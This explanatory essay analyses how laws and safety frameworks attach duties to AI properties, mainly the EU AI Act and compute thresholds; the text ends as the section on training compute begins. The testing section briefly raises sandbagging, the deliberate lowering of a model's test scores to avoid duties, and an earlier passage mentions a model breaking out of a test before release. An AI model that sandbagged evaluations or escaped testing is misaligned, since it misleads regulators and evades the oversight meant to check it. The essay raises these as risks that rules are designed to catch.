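# Which properties of AI systems laws and safety frameworks regulate, and where they confuse them

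## What properties of an AI system can a rule attach to?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people associate with thinking, such as recognising faces, translating text, driving cars or writing software. Governments began to write rules for these systems in the late 2010s. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen et al., 2026), a handbook for lawmakers, dates the first definition of AI in US federal law to 2018, when Congress put one into a defence act. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and several US states have passed their own laws. The leading AI companies have also published safety frameworks, voluntary documents that describe what each company will do if one of its systems becomes dangerous.

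Drafters of these texts have found it hard to state which systems they cover. In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force on the city's "automated decision systems". *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) recounts that a city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. Eighteen months later the task force had given up on the wider subject and was only trying to decide which systems deserved oversight.

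One way to decide which AI systems a rule covers is to pick a property and apply the rule to every system that has it. Four properties come up often: capability, autonomy, generality and sentience. People easily confuse them because the popular picture of an advanced AI combines all four in a clever system that acts on its own, can take on any task and has feelings.

### Six terms

Capability is what a system can do when someone asks it to and equips it for the task. A system has a capability even when it isn't using it, just as a woman who speaks Portuguese still knows the language while she is silent.

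Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. A washing machine, which runs through its cycle alone, has more autonomy than an electric drill, which stops when the user releases the switch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make. An AI agent is an AI model (the trained program at the core of a system) that runs in a repeating loop with tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal. The paper grades agents by the user's role. From the least autonomous agent to the most, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model with the same tools can operate at any of the five levels.

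Generality is the range of tasks a system performs competently. A penknife, for example, is more general than a corkscrew. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) cites a definition that counts only the tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". Under this definition, a system that attempts everything and does it badly is not general, so any measure of generality includes a minimum level of capability.

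Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A dog that burns its paw in a fire feels pain, while a smoke alarm reacts to the same fire and, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. There is no agreed test for sentience in machines.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. A driver may be able to reach 180 kilometres an hour but never exceed the speed limit. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "can do" and "tends to do". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an AI model's tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact.

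Capabilities and propensities behave differently when researchers measure them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) starts from a standard model in psychological testing, in which the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the chance of success. The model for a propensity is the product of two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), rescaled to peak at 1. Success is then likely only when θ, which now measures the propensity, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

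One paper gives the example of a choice between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 500. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars. An overly cautious system takes the first option and a reckless one takes the last, so both miss the option with the highest average payoff. In tests on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. A rule can use one cut-off to separate more capable systems from less capable ones, but it would need two limits for a trait like caution, because a system can have too much or too little of it.

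Affordance is what a system's surroundings let it do. A locksmith without tools knows how to open a locked door but cannot open it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access, and notes that they determine which capabilities it can use at a given time. It recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change them. This is sensible because a new connection can let a model use a capability it already had, without any retraining.

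A rule can also attach to what a system is permitted to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, being able to administer medication does not give a machine the authority to do so in a clinic, and a robot that runs a warehouse alone should not automatically get the same freedom in a care home, even though its abilities are the same in both places. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the idea to software agents, arguing that an assessment of what an agent can do should inform how much autonomy it gets but not determine it alone.

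### How the properties come apart

Capability, breadth, autonomy and the capacity to feel do not always occur together. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but very narrow. It does in minutes what could take a laboratory months, and it is useless for almost anything else. A thermostat has a good deal of autonomy, since it runs for years without supervision, but it can only switch the heating on and off. A chatbot that only returns text can discuss law, cookery and chemistry, but it takes no action in the world beyond its replies. A hen very probably feels pain but cannot follow an argument, while a program that plays perfect draughts gives no reason to think that it feels anything.

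Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four real systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy, but not on sentience. Goal complexity is how intricate a goal the system can pursue. Efficacy is how much the system can change its surroundings, with more weight for physical surroundings than for simulated ones.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
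| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a text chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are the two researchers' own judgements, and all four systems are now old, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. The driverless car scores highest for autonomy and efficacy but lower than the chatbot for generality. A rule based on generality would therefore cover the chatbot before the car, even though only the car can run someone over. Basing the rule on autonomy would reverse that order.

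These properties are often related in practice. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, the autonomy levels in one influential scheme correlate with its levels of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe how a single change, such as giving a model tools or better reasoning, can raise several scores at once. One property is therefore often fair evidence of another. This makes them easy to confuse, and the mistake can go unnoticed until an unusual system has one without the other.

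### Facts outside the system

A rule can also attach to something other than these properties. It can cover a particular use, such as facial recognition by the police, whatever the software behind it. It can depend on the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act, as Adams and colleagues note, sets its threshold for very large online platforms and search engines at 45 million users a month. A rule can depend on the size of the developer, so that a start-up is exempt from duties that a rich company must meet. It can also attach to release, as in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which applied to companies "placing on the market or putting into service" an AI system.

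Officials can check facts like these from contracts, accounts and traffic figures, without testing the system. But a rule based on them can cover one copy of a model and exempt an identical copy. A model that its developer uses only in its own offices can do everything the same model can do once it is on sale. Whether that is a flaw depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. If the danger is that millions of people will rely on bad advice, the number of users is close to what the rule needs to measure. If the danger is that someone steals the model or that it breaks out of a test, a rule that applies only after release starts too late, because either can happen before then.

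### Harm, property and trigger

Drink-driving law separates three things that AI rules often merge. The harm is death and injury on the road. The property lawmakers blame is impaired driving. The trigger, the fact that makes the law apply, is the driver's blood alcohol concentration, which a police officer can measure at the roadside.

For an advanced AI model, the harm might be an attack with an engineered virus. The property would be the model's ability to guide a novice through making the virus, and the trigger might be the model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A small model may give good guidance, so the trigger would miss the property. A large model may also have the ability without it leading to the harm, if a shortage of laboratory equipment stops anyone from acting on the guidance.

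Lawmakers first have to choose which harm a rule should address. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts AI harms into six groups: false information, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Lawmakers without a clear goal risk being overwhelmed. A property that works as a trigger for rules on one group of harms can be worthless for another. For example, a model's size is poor evidence of whether a recruitment tool discriminates against women.

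The simplest mistake is to confuse a proxy with the property it represents. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, as training compute does for dangerous ability. An official would make this mistake if a company reported that its new model fell below a compute threshold and the official concluded that the model could not help anyone build a weapon, even though the threshold doesn't measure that ability.

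Drafters can also combine several properties in one definition. The US defence act of 2018 describes AI in five ways, and a system needs to fit only one of them. One description covers systems that work "without significant human oversight", which is a test of autonomy. Another covers systems that perform tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, which is a test of capability. Others depend on whether a system's designers meant it to think like a human or act rationally, or on the techniques it uses. Adams and colleagues find the definition far too broad, because the clause on techniques could cover basic statistical models, and they point out that nobody has said how much oversight is "significant". They explain that the Department of Defense wanted a shared vocabulary and a basis for its budget, and that a broad definition would still fit as the technology changed. Even inside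 the department, the breadth made it possible for people to label conventional software as AI to secure funding, and it gave acquisition officials no clear boundary. Further problems followed when others borrowed the wording for rules that needed more precision.

A third error is to infer one property from another. *Defining AI Agents* reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A high score shows that an agent could do those tasks alone, but not how often it stops to consult its user, which Feng and colleagues want evaluators to measure separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is open to the same criticism, because from level 1 upwards it describes each grade of autonomy by what the system "can" or "is able to" do.

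Lawmakers can also use a proxy deliberately. Voting laws, for example, use age as a proxy for maturity. This excludes some mature sixteen-year-olds and lets some immature adults vote, but legislators accept these errors because examining every citizen would be impractical, more expensive and open to abuse. A proxy for a property of AI is defensible on the same terms, provided that the drafters have some idea how often the proxy and the property diverge, and that someone has the power to change the threshold if they diverge further. It also matters what the rule triggers, since a false alarm is far more serious if crossing a compute threshold leads to a ban than if it only obliges a company to test its model.

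### What a legal definition has to do

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) drew on EU and US law to set out six requirements for legal definitions, then tested existing definitions of AI against them. A later version of the article also covers the 2021 EU proposal.

| Requirement | What the definition should do | Legal origin | Do definitions of AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
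| No over-inclusion | Leave out cases that, given the rule's aim, need no regulation | Proportionality | No |
| No under-inclusion | Take in every case the rule ought to reach | Effectiveness | No |
| Precision | Make it clear whether a given case falls inside | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) | No |
| Understandability | Follow ordinary language, so that non-experts can apply it | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) | Debatable |
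| Practicability | Allow a decision with little effort, from information people usually have | Good legislative practice | Debatable |
| Flexibility | Accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice | Yes |

The same definition can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Suppose a law defines AI as any system able to achieve goals in the world. It then covers game-playing programs, which need no regulator. It also leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal, even though that failure is what makes it dangerous. A rule that applies only to highly capable systems will therefore miss harm caused by a lack of capability.

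Schuett proposes defining the risks a rule targets instead of defining AI, partly through specific capabilities, but capabilities can also be hard to use in rules. Industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, so that capability doesn't distinguish them. Schuett also compares two virtual assistants, one that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays and one that can buy things, and treats the power to buy as a capability. In the terms used here, it is mostly an affordance, because the same program could be either assistant, depending on whether it has the owner's card details.

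Schuett concedes that the verdicts are subjective and the list is probably incomplete. The "yes" that capabilities receive for precision looks generous today. Whether a machine has a working arm is a yes-or-no question, but skill at persuasion or at writing malicious code comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a cut-off. The requirements also conflict with one another. A threshold such as 45 million users scores well on precision and practicability but misclassifies some cases.

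O'Shaughnessy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes a similar trade-off in definitions of AI. Human-based definitions compare machines with people. A US defence strategy, for instance, refers to tasks that "normally require human intelligence". Such definitions are vague but can cover new inventions. Capability-based definitions list technical functions. The 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for example, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". These definitions are easier for lawyers to apply but date quickly. The OECD's list arguably left out programs that generate pictures and text, and an EU draft based on it had to add the word "content". The label "capability-based" is slightly misleading, since such a list names kinds of output but sets no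 standard for how well a system must produce them.

O'Shaughnessy advises legislators to start with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where a harm is specific to complex systems. The best evidence for this comes from Britain, where regulators used an algorithm to work out pupils' grades from teachers' assessments and historical data after the pandemic cancelled school exams in 2020. The algorithm used statistical methods that were decades old, so a law limited to sophisticated systems would not have covered it. Yet it caused the kind of outcry over bias and secrecy that people expect from modern AI, and senior civil servants resigned.

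O'Shaughnessy also suggests that, for some settings, legislators pass a broad, human-based definition and leave agencies to write precise ones. That has become riskier in the United States. Adams and colleagues point to the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Congress can still delegate the task, but it must do so clearly.

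Whether a rule applies seldom depends on the definition of AI alone. Adams and colleagues observe that companion terms such as "high-risk system" and "consequential decision" often determine who has duties and when. Schuett similarly called the definition of AI in the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act an "empty shell" around two lists, one of techniques and one of uses.

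## Does the EU AI Act regulate use, autonomy, generality or capability?

Most duties under the EU AI Act depend on how people use a system. The Act still has the structure that Schuett identified in the 2021 draft, in which a broad definition of AI sets the outer limit of the law and other provisions determine who has duties. Autonomy is part of that definition but excludes very little. Generality and capability matter mainly in a separate set of rules for AI models, which legislators added after the 2021 proposal.

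| Layer | Main provisions | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Article 3(1) | Some autonomy, plus an ability to infer | Only a duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| Prohibited practices | Article 5 | A practice or an intended purpose; for two new bans, also capability without safeguards | Ban |
| High-risk systems | Article 6, Annexes I and III | Intended purpose, or a role in a product's safety | Documentation, data quality, human oversight, conformity assessment |
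| Transparency | Article 50 | Contact with people, or synthetic output | Disclosure and marking |
| General-purpose AI model | Article 3(63) | Generality, with some minimum of capability | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Articles 3(64), 3(65) and 51, Annex XIII | High-impact capabilities, or an equivalent impact | Model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |

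### Autonomy and inference

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system may keep learning after release but does not have to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break this definition into seven elements and explain each.

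The Act mentions "varying levels" of autonomy but sets no minimum. Recital 12 refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". (Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law that help courts interpret its articles but create no duties of their own.) The Commission takes this wording to exclude only systems that people control entirely by hand. A program that needs someone to type in every input still meets the autonomy condition if it then produces an output that no person specified exactly. Spam filters meet it, as do chatbots that answer one question at a time. Systems at all five levels that Feng and colleagues describe for AI agents would meet it too.

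The Commission adds that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because a system's capacity to infer makes it autonomous. That is doubtful if autonomy means acting without a person's direction or approval. A simple thermostat is autonomous in that sense, but it lies outside the Act because it follows a rule that an engineer wrote and infers nothing. A translation program infers a great deal but does nothing until someone pastes in a text. The Commission has confused how a system arrives at its outputs with how closely people supervise it. This has little practical effect, because the definition requires both elements and almost every system that infers will pass the test for autonomy.

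The requirement to infer therefore mostly determines what the Act counts as an AI system. It covers software that learns from data, such as a spam filter trained on labelled emails, and software that reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded, such as the early programs for medical diagnosis. It leaves out programs that only follow rules people wrote. The European Commission lists ordinary spreadsheets among the exclusions, which would have settled the New York agency's worry. It also lists sales dashboards, database filters and a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

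Some of these exclusions depend on how well a system performs. The Commission excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system uses machine learning. It also treats a method's long-established use as a sign that the method is only "basic data processing". This adds a rough test of capability to a definition that has none, and the test is a poor guide to harm. A company that sold something like Britain's 2020 exam-grading algorithm in the EU could argue that the algorithm was not AI because its methods were old. The boundary is also unclear, and the Commission concedes that nobody can draw up a complete list of what is in or out. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques of AI, but excludes a chess program that uses a classic algorithm to search for its moves. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice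 can settle what the definition means.

The Commission's account of outputs contains a better treatment of autonomy. A hiring program that ranks candidates makes recommendations if a manager reads the list before choosing. If the employer's software applies the ranking automatically, the same program is making decisions. Nothing inside the program has changed, so its autonomy comes from the arrangement around it. (The Commission is less clear a few lines earlier, where it describes predictions as the output that needs the least human involvement, although it goes on to describe decisions as fully automated.)

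The Act's low bar for autonomy is defensible because meeting it triggers few obligations. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no regulatory requirements, although Article 4 requires everyone who provides or deploys an AI system to support AI literacy among their staff. A system's degree of autonomy does not make it high-risk, but it affects what the provider of a high-risk system must do to ensure that people can oversee it. This reasoning does not address whether the Act deals adequately with AI agents.

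### Use and intended purpose

The bans and the high-risk rules depend mainly on use. The Act's term is "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use for which the provider intends the system. This depends on what the provider sells the system for and on the instructions that come with it. The European Commission distinguishes intended purpose from a system's objectives, which are internal to the software. For example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks.

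Annex III lists the sensitive fields, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A crude program for sorting job applications can be high-risk because of that purpose. A far more capable assistant that its provider sells for drafting emails is not high-risk on this ground, even though it could sort applications better. Lawmakers concerned about unfair hiring have good reason to draw the line this way, because a crude program can treat applicants at least as unfairly as a capable one.

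AI can also be high-risk as a "safety component" of a product that EU safety law already covers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, rewrote the definition of this term because the old one risked being too broad. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that providers use solely for automation, convenience, efficiency or similar functions does not qualify unless its failure would put people in danger. The legislators explicitly said that automation is not in itself a sign of danger. For example, software that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, while software that shortens the wait for a lift normally would not, although both run without a human operator.

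Regulating by intended purpose has a weakness because the provider decides what that purpose is. A company could sell an image generator for fashion design while knowing that customers use it to undress photographs of real people. The Omnibus addresses this with two new bans, one covering AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covering child sexual abuse material. Providers break the rules if they market a system for either purpose. They also break them if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design, training, capabilities or features make such output foreseeable and reproducible without major technical changes. Users break the rules only if they use the system for either purpose.

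The second route for providers refers to capability, but capability alone is not enough. According to the recitals, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. The safeguards the EU suggests act on different properties. Cleaning the training data can reduce what a model is able to produce. Refusal training changes the model's propensity, so that it declines requests it could fulfil. An output filter leaves the model unchanged and blocks the image before the user sees it. Providers can combine these measures as they like, provided they reliably prevent the harm. This is one of the clearer rules in the amended Act because the drafters kept the harm, the capability and the safeguards separate.

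### Generality, by way of compute

The rules for models start from generality. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can "competently" perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The word "competently" adds a minimum level of capability, but the Act does not specify that level or how wide the range of tasks must be.

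Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) "should be considered to display significant generality" if its developers trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision. In self-supervised training, a model learns from raw material without human labels, for example by predicting the next word in a text. The legislators infer what a model can do from its size and how its developers trained it.

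The European Commission turned that inference into a working rule in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as an indicative test, if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Officials preferred compute to parameter count because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in their view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

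The Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP does not quite match recital 98. A common approximation puts training compute at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches the threshold only after about 17 trillion tokens. If it is trained on two trillion, which is still a great deal of text, it uses 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That model arguably satisfies recital 98 but falls well below the Commission's threshold.

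It would have exceeded the threshold in the draft. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's analysis, reports that the version for public consultation suggested 10^22 FLOP as a proxy for generality and capability. The Commission explains the tenfold increase in a footnote. Several of its reference models with less than 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This explanation concerns who made the models and why. It may justify sparing those developers some compliance work, but it isn't evidence that the models were less general than the Commission had thought.

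The European Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and its own examples show how the proxy fails. It describes eight types of model, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and each able to do only a narrow set of tasks. By its account six of them meet the criterion:

- a model that transcribes speech
- a model that reads text aloud
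- a model that raises the resolution of images
- a model that fills in missing parts of images
- a model that writes songs from text prompts
- a model that makes sound effects and can produce some poor-quality speech

The other two, one for playing chess or video games and one for modelling the weather or physical systems, fail the criterion because they generate neither language nor images from text. None of the eight is a general-purpose model. The Commission excludes the six that meet the criterion because, under the Act's definition, a model with a narrow set of tasks is not general. (The two image models are doubtful cases even under the criterion, which requires generating images from text, because the Commission says only that they can generate images.) Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP is still a general-purpose model if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

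This is a reasonable way to use a proxy. Developers can check the number, the Commission states openly which property it stands for, and either side can argue that the number misclassifies a particular model. A mistake also has limited consequences, because a provider at this level mostly has to produce documents: technical information for regulators and for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these requirements. However, disputes about the property itself are hard to settle. A company whose speech model has also learned to summarise and translate must argue about how many tasks make a "wide range", and the guidelines give it no way to count them.

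### Measuring generality directly

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose testing a model's abilities and working out its generality from the results. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the paper in a set of studies by outside experts, which do not represent the Commission's position.

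They begin with a list of 14 cognitive abilities that draws on a long-standing theory of human intelligence, and pick four that they consider most relevant:

- attention and search, which is finding relevant information
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The choice leaves out planning, navigation and physical movement, among others. The four researchers accept that a different selection could be just as defensible.

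They then need scores that are comparable across tests. Average accuracy isn't, because 70% on an easy test may show less ability than 40% on a hard one. Their method takes more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks and has a language model use written rubrics to rate how much of each ability every question demands. A logic puzzle in plain words might demand a lot of reasoning and very little searching. To score a model on reasoning, the evaluators group questions by how much reasoning they demand and drop any that demand more of some other ability, so that a failure probably reflects weak reasoning. The model's score is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

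Burden and colleagues would judge competence using levels based on what share of people can answer a question. At level 3, for instance, about one person in 1,000 can. Evaluators could measure the lower levels with a few dozen volunteers per question. At level 5 they would need about 100,000 people to see a single success, so the researchers suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts. A model will also look more or less competent depending on which group of volunteers sets the standard, because a question most of the public can't answer may be routine for chemists.

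The last step turns four scores into one verdict, and how they are combined can determine the model's legal category. For example, a model might score 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Way of combining the scores | Calculation | Result | General-purpose at a cut-off of 0.5? | At a cut-off of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
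| Geometric mean | Fourth root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| Harmonic mean | 4 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) | 0.30 | No | No |

The arithmetic mean lets three strong domains make up for a weak one. The harmonic mean drops sharply when one domain is weak, because it is calculated from the scores' reciprocals, and a low score has a large reciprocal. The model would be included under a rule that required a pass in three of the four domains, but not under one that required all four. None of these answers is more scientific than the others. If the law is meant to cover models that many businesses will build on, one weak domain hardly matters and the arithmetic mean makes sense. If "wide range" means that a model should not fail badly at anything basic, the harmonic mean is closer to the text.

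The choice of mean has mattered much less with real models. Burden and colleagues scored 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on the test's own scale, without the human calibration. Each model's abilities were fairly even across domains, so its three means were close. The cut-off had far more effect. By the study's averages, eight of the 15 count as general-purpose at a cut-off of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5, whichever mean is used.

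The researchers suggest that a score of 4.0 fits what people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and give OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o scores only 3.90 in their own table. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, scores 3.73 and would also fall short. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, made by training a small model on a stronger model's answers, scores 4.13 and would pass. A Llama model with about a billion parameters scores 1.61, although recital 98 suggests that a model of that size should count as general. These models are old now, but they show that a model's size and its measured ability can differ widely.

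It is less clear that the method measures generality. All four domain scores measure capability, so the average rises when a model gets better at tasks it could already do. OpenAI's o1 scores 5.33 against GPT-4o's 3.90, mostly because it can answer harder questions in the same domains. A cut-off at 4.0 therefore separates stronger language models from weaker ones, even though some of the weaker ones may do just as many kinds of task. A measure of breadth would set a modest standard of competence and count the domains in which a model meets it. The researchers' pass-or-fail option does something like this, but with only four domains it can measure breadth only coarsely.

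Testing also has practical problems. Access to web search or a calculator can raise a model's score, so officials would have to decide which tools to allow. A developer that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to lower its model's score on purpose, which the study calls sandbagging, but doing so would not lower the compute figure. For now, the Commission's rough compute threshold with a right of appeal is probably the better trigger, and a test like this one would be most useful for deciding appeals.

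### High-impact capabilities and reach

The strictest duties fall on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest this presumption with benchmark results and other evidence of what its model can do.

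Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition compares models with each other instead of setting a fixed level of ability, and the European Commission confirms that the level required will move as models improve. Suppose that a model in 2026 can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Once several better models are on the market, it may no longer be among the most advanced, but its advice on viruses will be just as good. The definition also doesn't make clear whether a model has to match the leaders across the board or only in one dangerous subject. A relative test keeps the rules focused on the frontier, where the risks are least familiar, but it is a poor way to track a specific danger, which depends on a fixed level of skill.

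The AI Act seems inconsistent about whether reach, meaning how many people and businesses a model affects, can make a risk systemic without advanced capabilities. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society. On that wording, reach makes a risk systemic only if the risk comes from advanced capabilities. Recital 111, however, lists a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The two passages therefore give different answers for a mediocre chatbot with 100 million users. Its bad advice could do real damage, but the damage would come from its popularity and from mistakes that better models would make less often.

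The Act's plainest conflation is in the same recital, where the legislators wrote that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". No single number is likely to predict all three well. For example, an image model can be popular but fairly narrow, and a small language model can attempt almost anything but do little of it well enough to be dangerous. The legislators were more careful about compute, which they called only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and they wanted officials to adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

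If the Commission itself designates a model, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A list suits case-by-case decisions because officials can see when a model scores high on one criterion and low on another, which a single threshold would hide.

Annex XIII applies autonomy and access to tools to a model, though, and these usually belong to a system. The Act never defines "AI model" by itself. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that definitions often leave the boundary between a model and a system unclear. They propose that a model is the trained parameters and the architecture, while a system is the model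 plus other components, including an interface. They describe a Chinese case in which the makers of a chatbot application, AlienChat, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the application's developer and not the underlying model, because components of the application had led the model to produce the material. Under the researchers' definitions, a model has at most the potential for autonomy, and someone other than the model's developer may decide how much of it to use.

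Safeguards also count differently in the systemic-risk class than under the new bans on intimate images. Under the bans, a provider with adequate safeguards can lawfully sell a general image generator, but the European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk class. These positions are consistent because the bans require the safeguards themselves, while the systemic-risk rules require the provider to keep assessing and reducing risks. If a provider could leave the class by adding safeguards, it would then have no duty under these rules to maintain them. The classification therefore depends on what the model can do, and the duties address what it is likely to do after release.

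A model must also be general for its high-impact capabilities to place it in the systemic-risk class. A program that only designs proteins cannot be in that class, however dangerous its designs might be.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU is bringing these layers into force in stages, and the Omnibus changed the order. The definition of an AI system and the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Providers of new general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. General transparency duties also started on that date, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

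On 2 December 2026, new bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material also took effect, and the duty to mark synthetic content began to apply to generative systems that were on the market before August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists both changes.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a privacy think tank, also records.

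| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definition of an AI system, original bans, AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General transparency duties; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; marking of synthetic content by older generative systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
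| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The European Union said it delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would check them. Neither reason suggests that legislators stopped wanting duties to depend on use, but for now the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply while its duties for high-risk uses do not. In December 2026, a company that sells software for rejecting job applicants has no high-risk duties under the Act, while the developer of a new general-purpose model underneath that software must document the model and can be fined for failing to do so.

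## How well does training compute identify dangerous models?

Training compute indicates fairly well which models are the most advanced, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. Even so, the EU uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for its strictest duties on models. Laws in California, New York and South Korea, and a draft bill in the US Congress, use a threshold of 10^26.

### Why lawmakers count operations

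Lawmakers want some duties to start before a developer releases a dangerous model, and training compute is one of the few facts available before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, reports that a developer has a rough estimate of compute 3 to 12 months before training, when it plans its data centres, and a reliable one in the last two weeks, when it commits the chips. Training then usually takes two to six months, which gives a regulator time to prepare.

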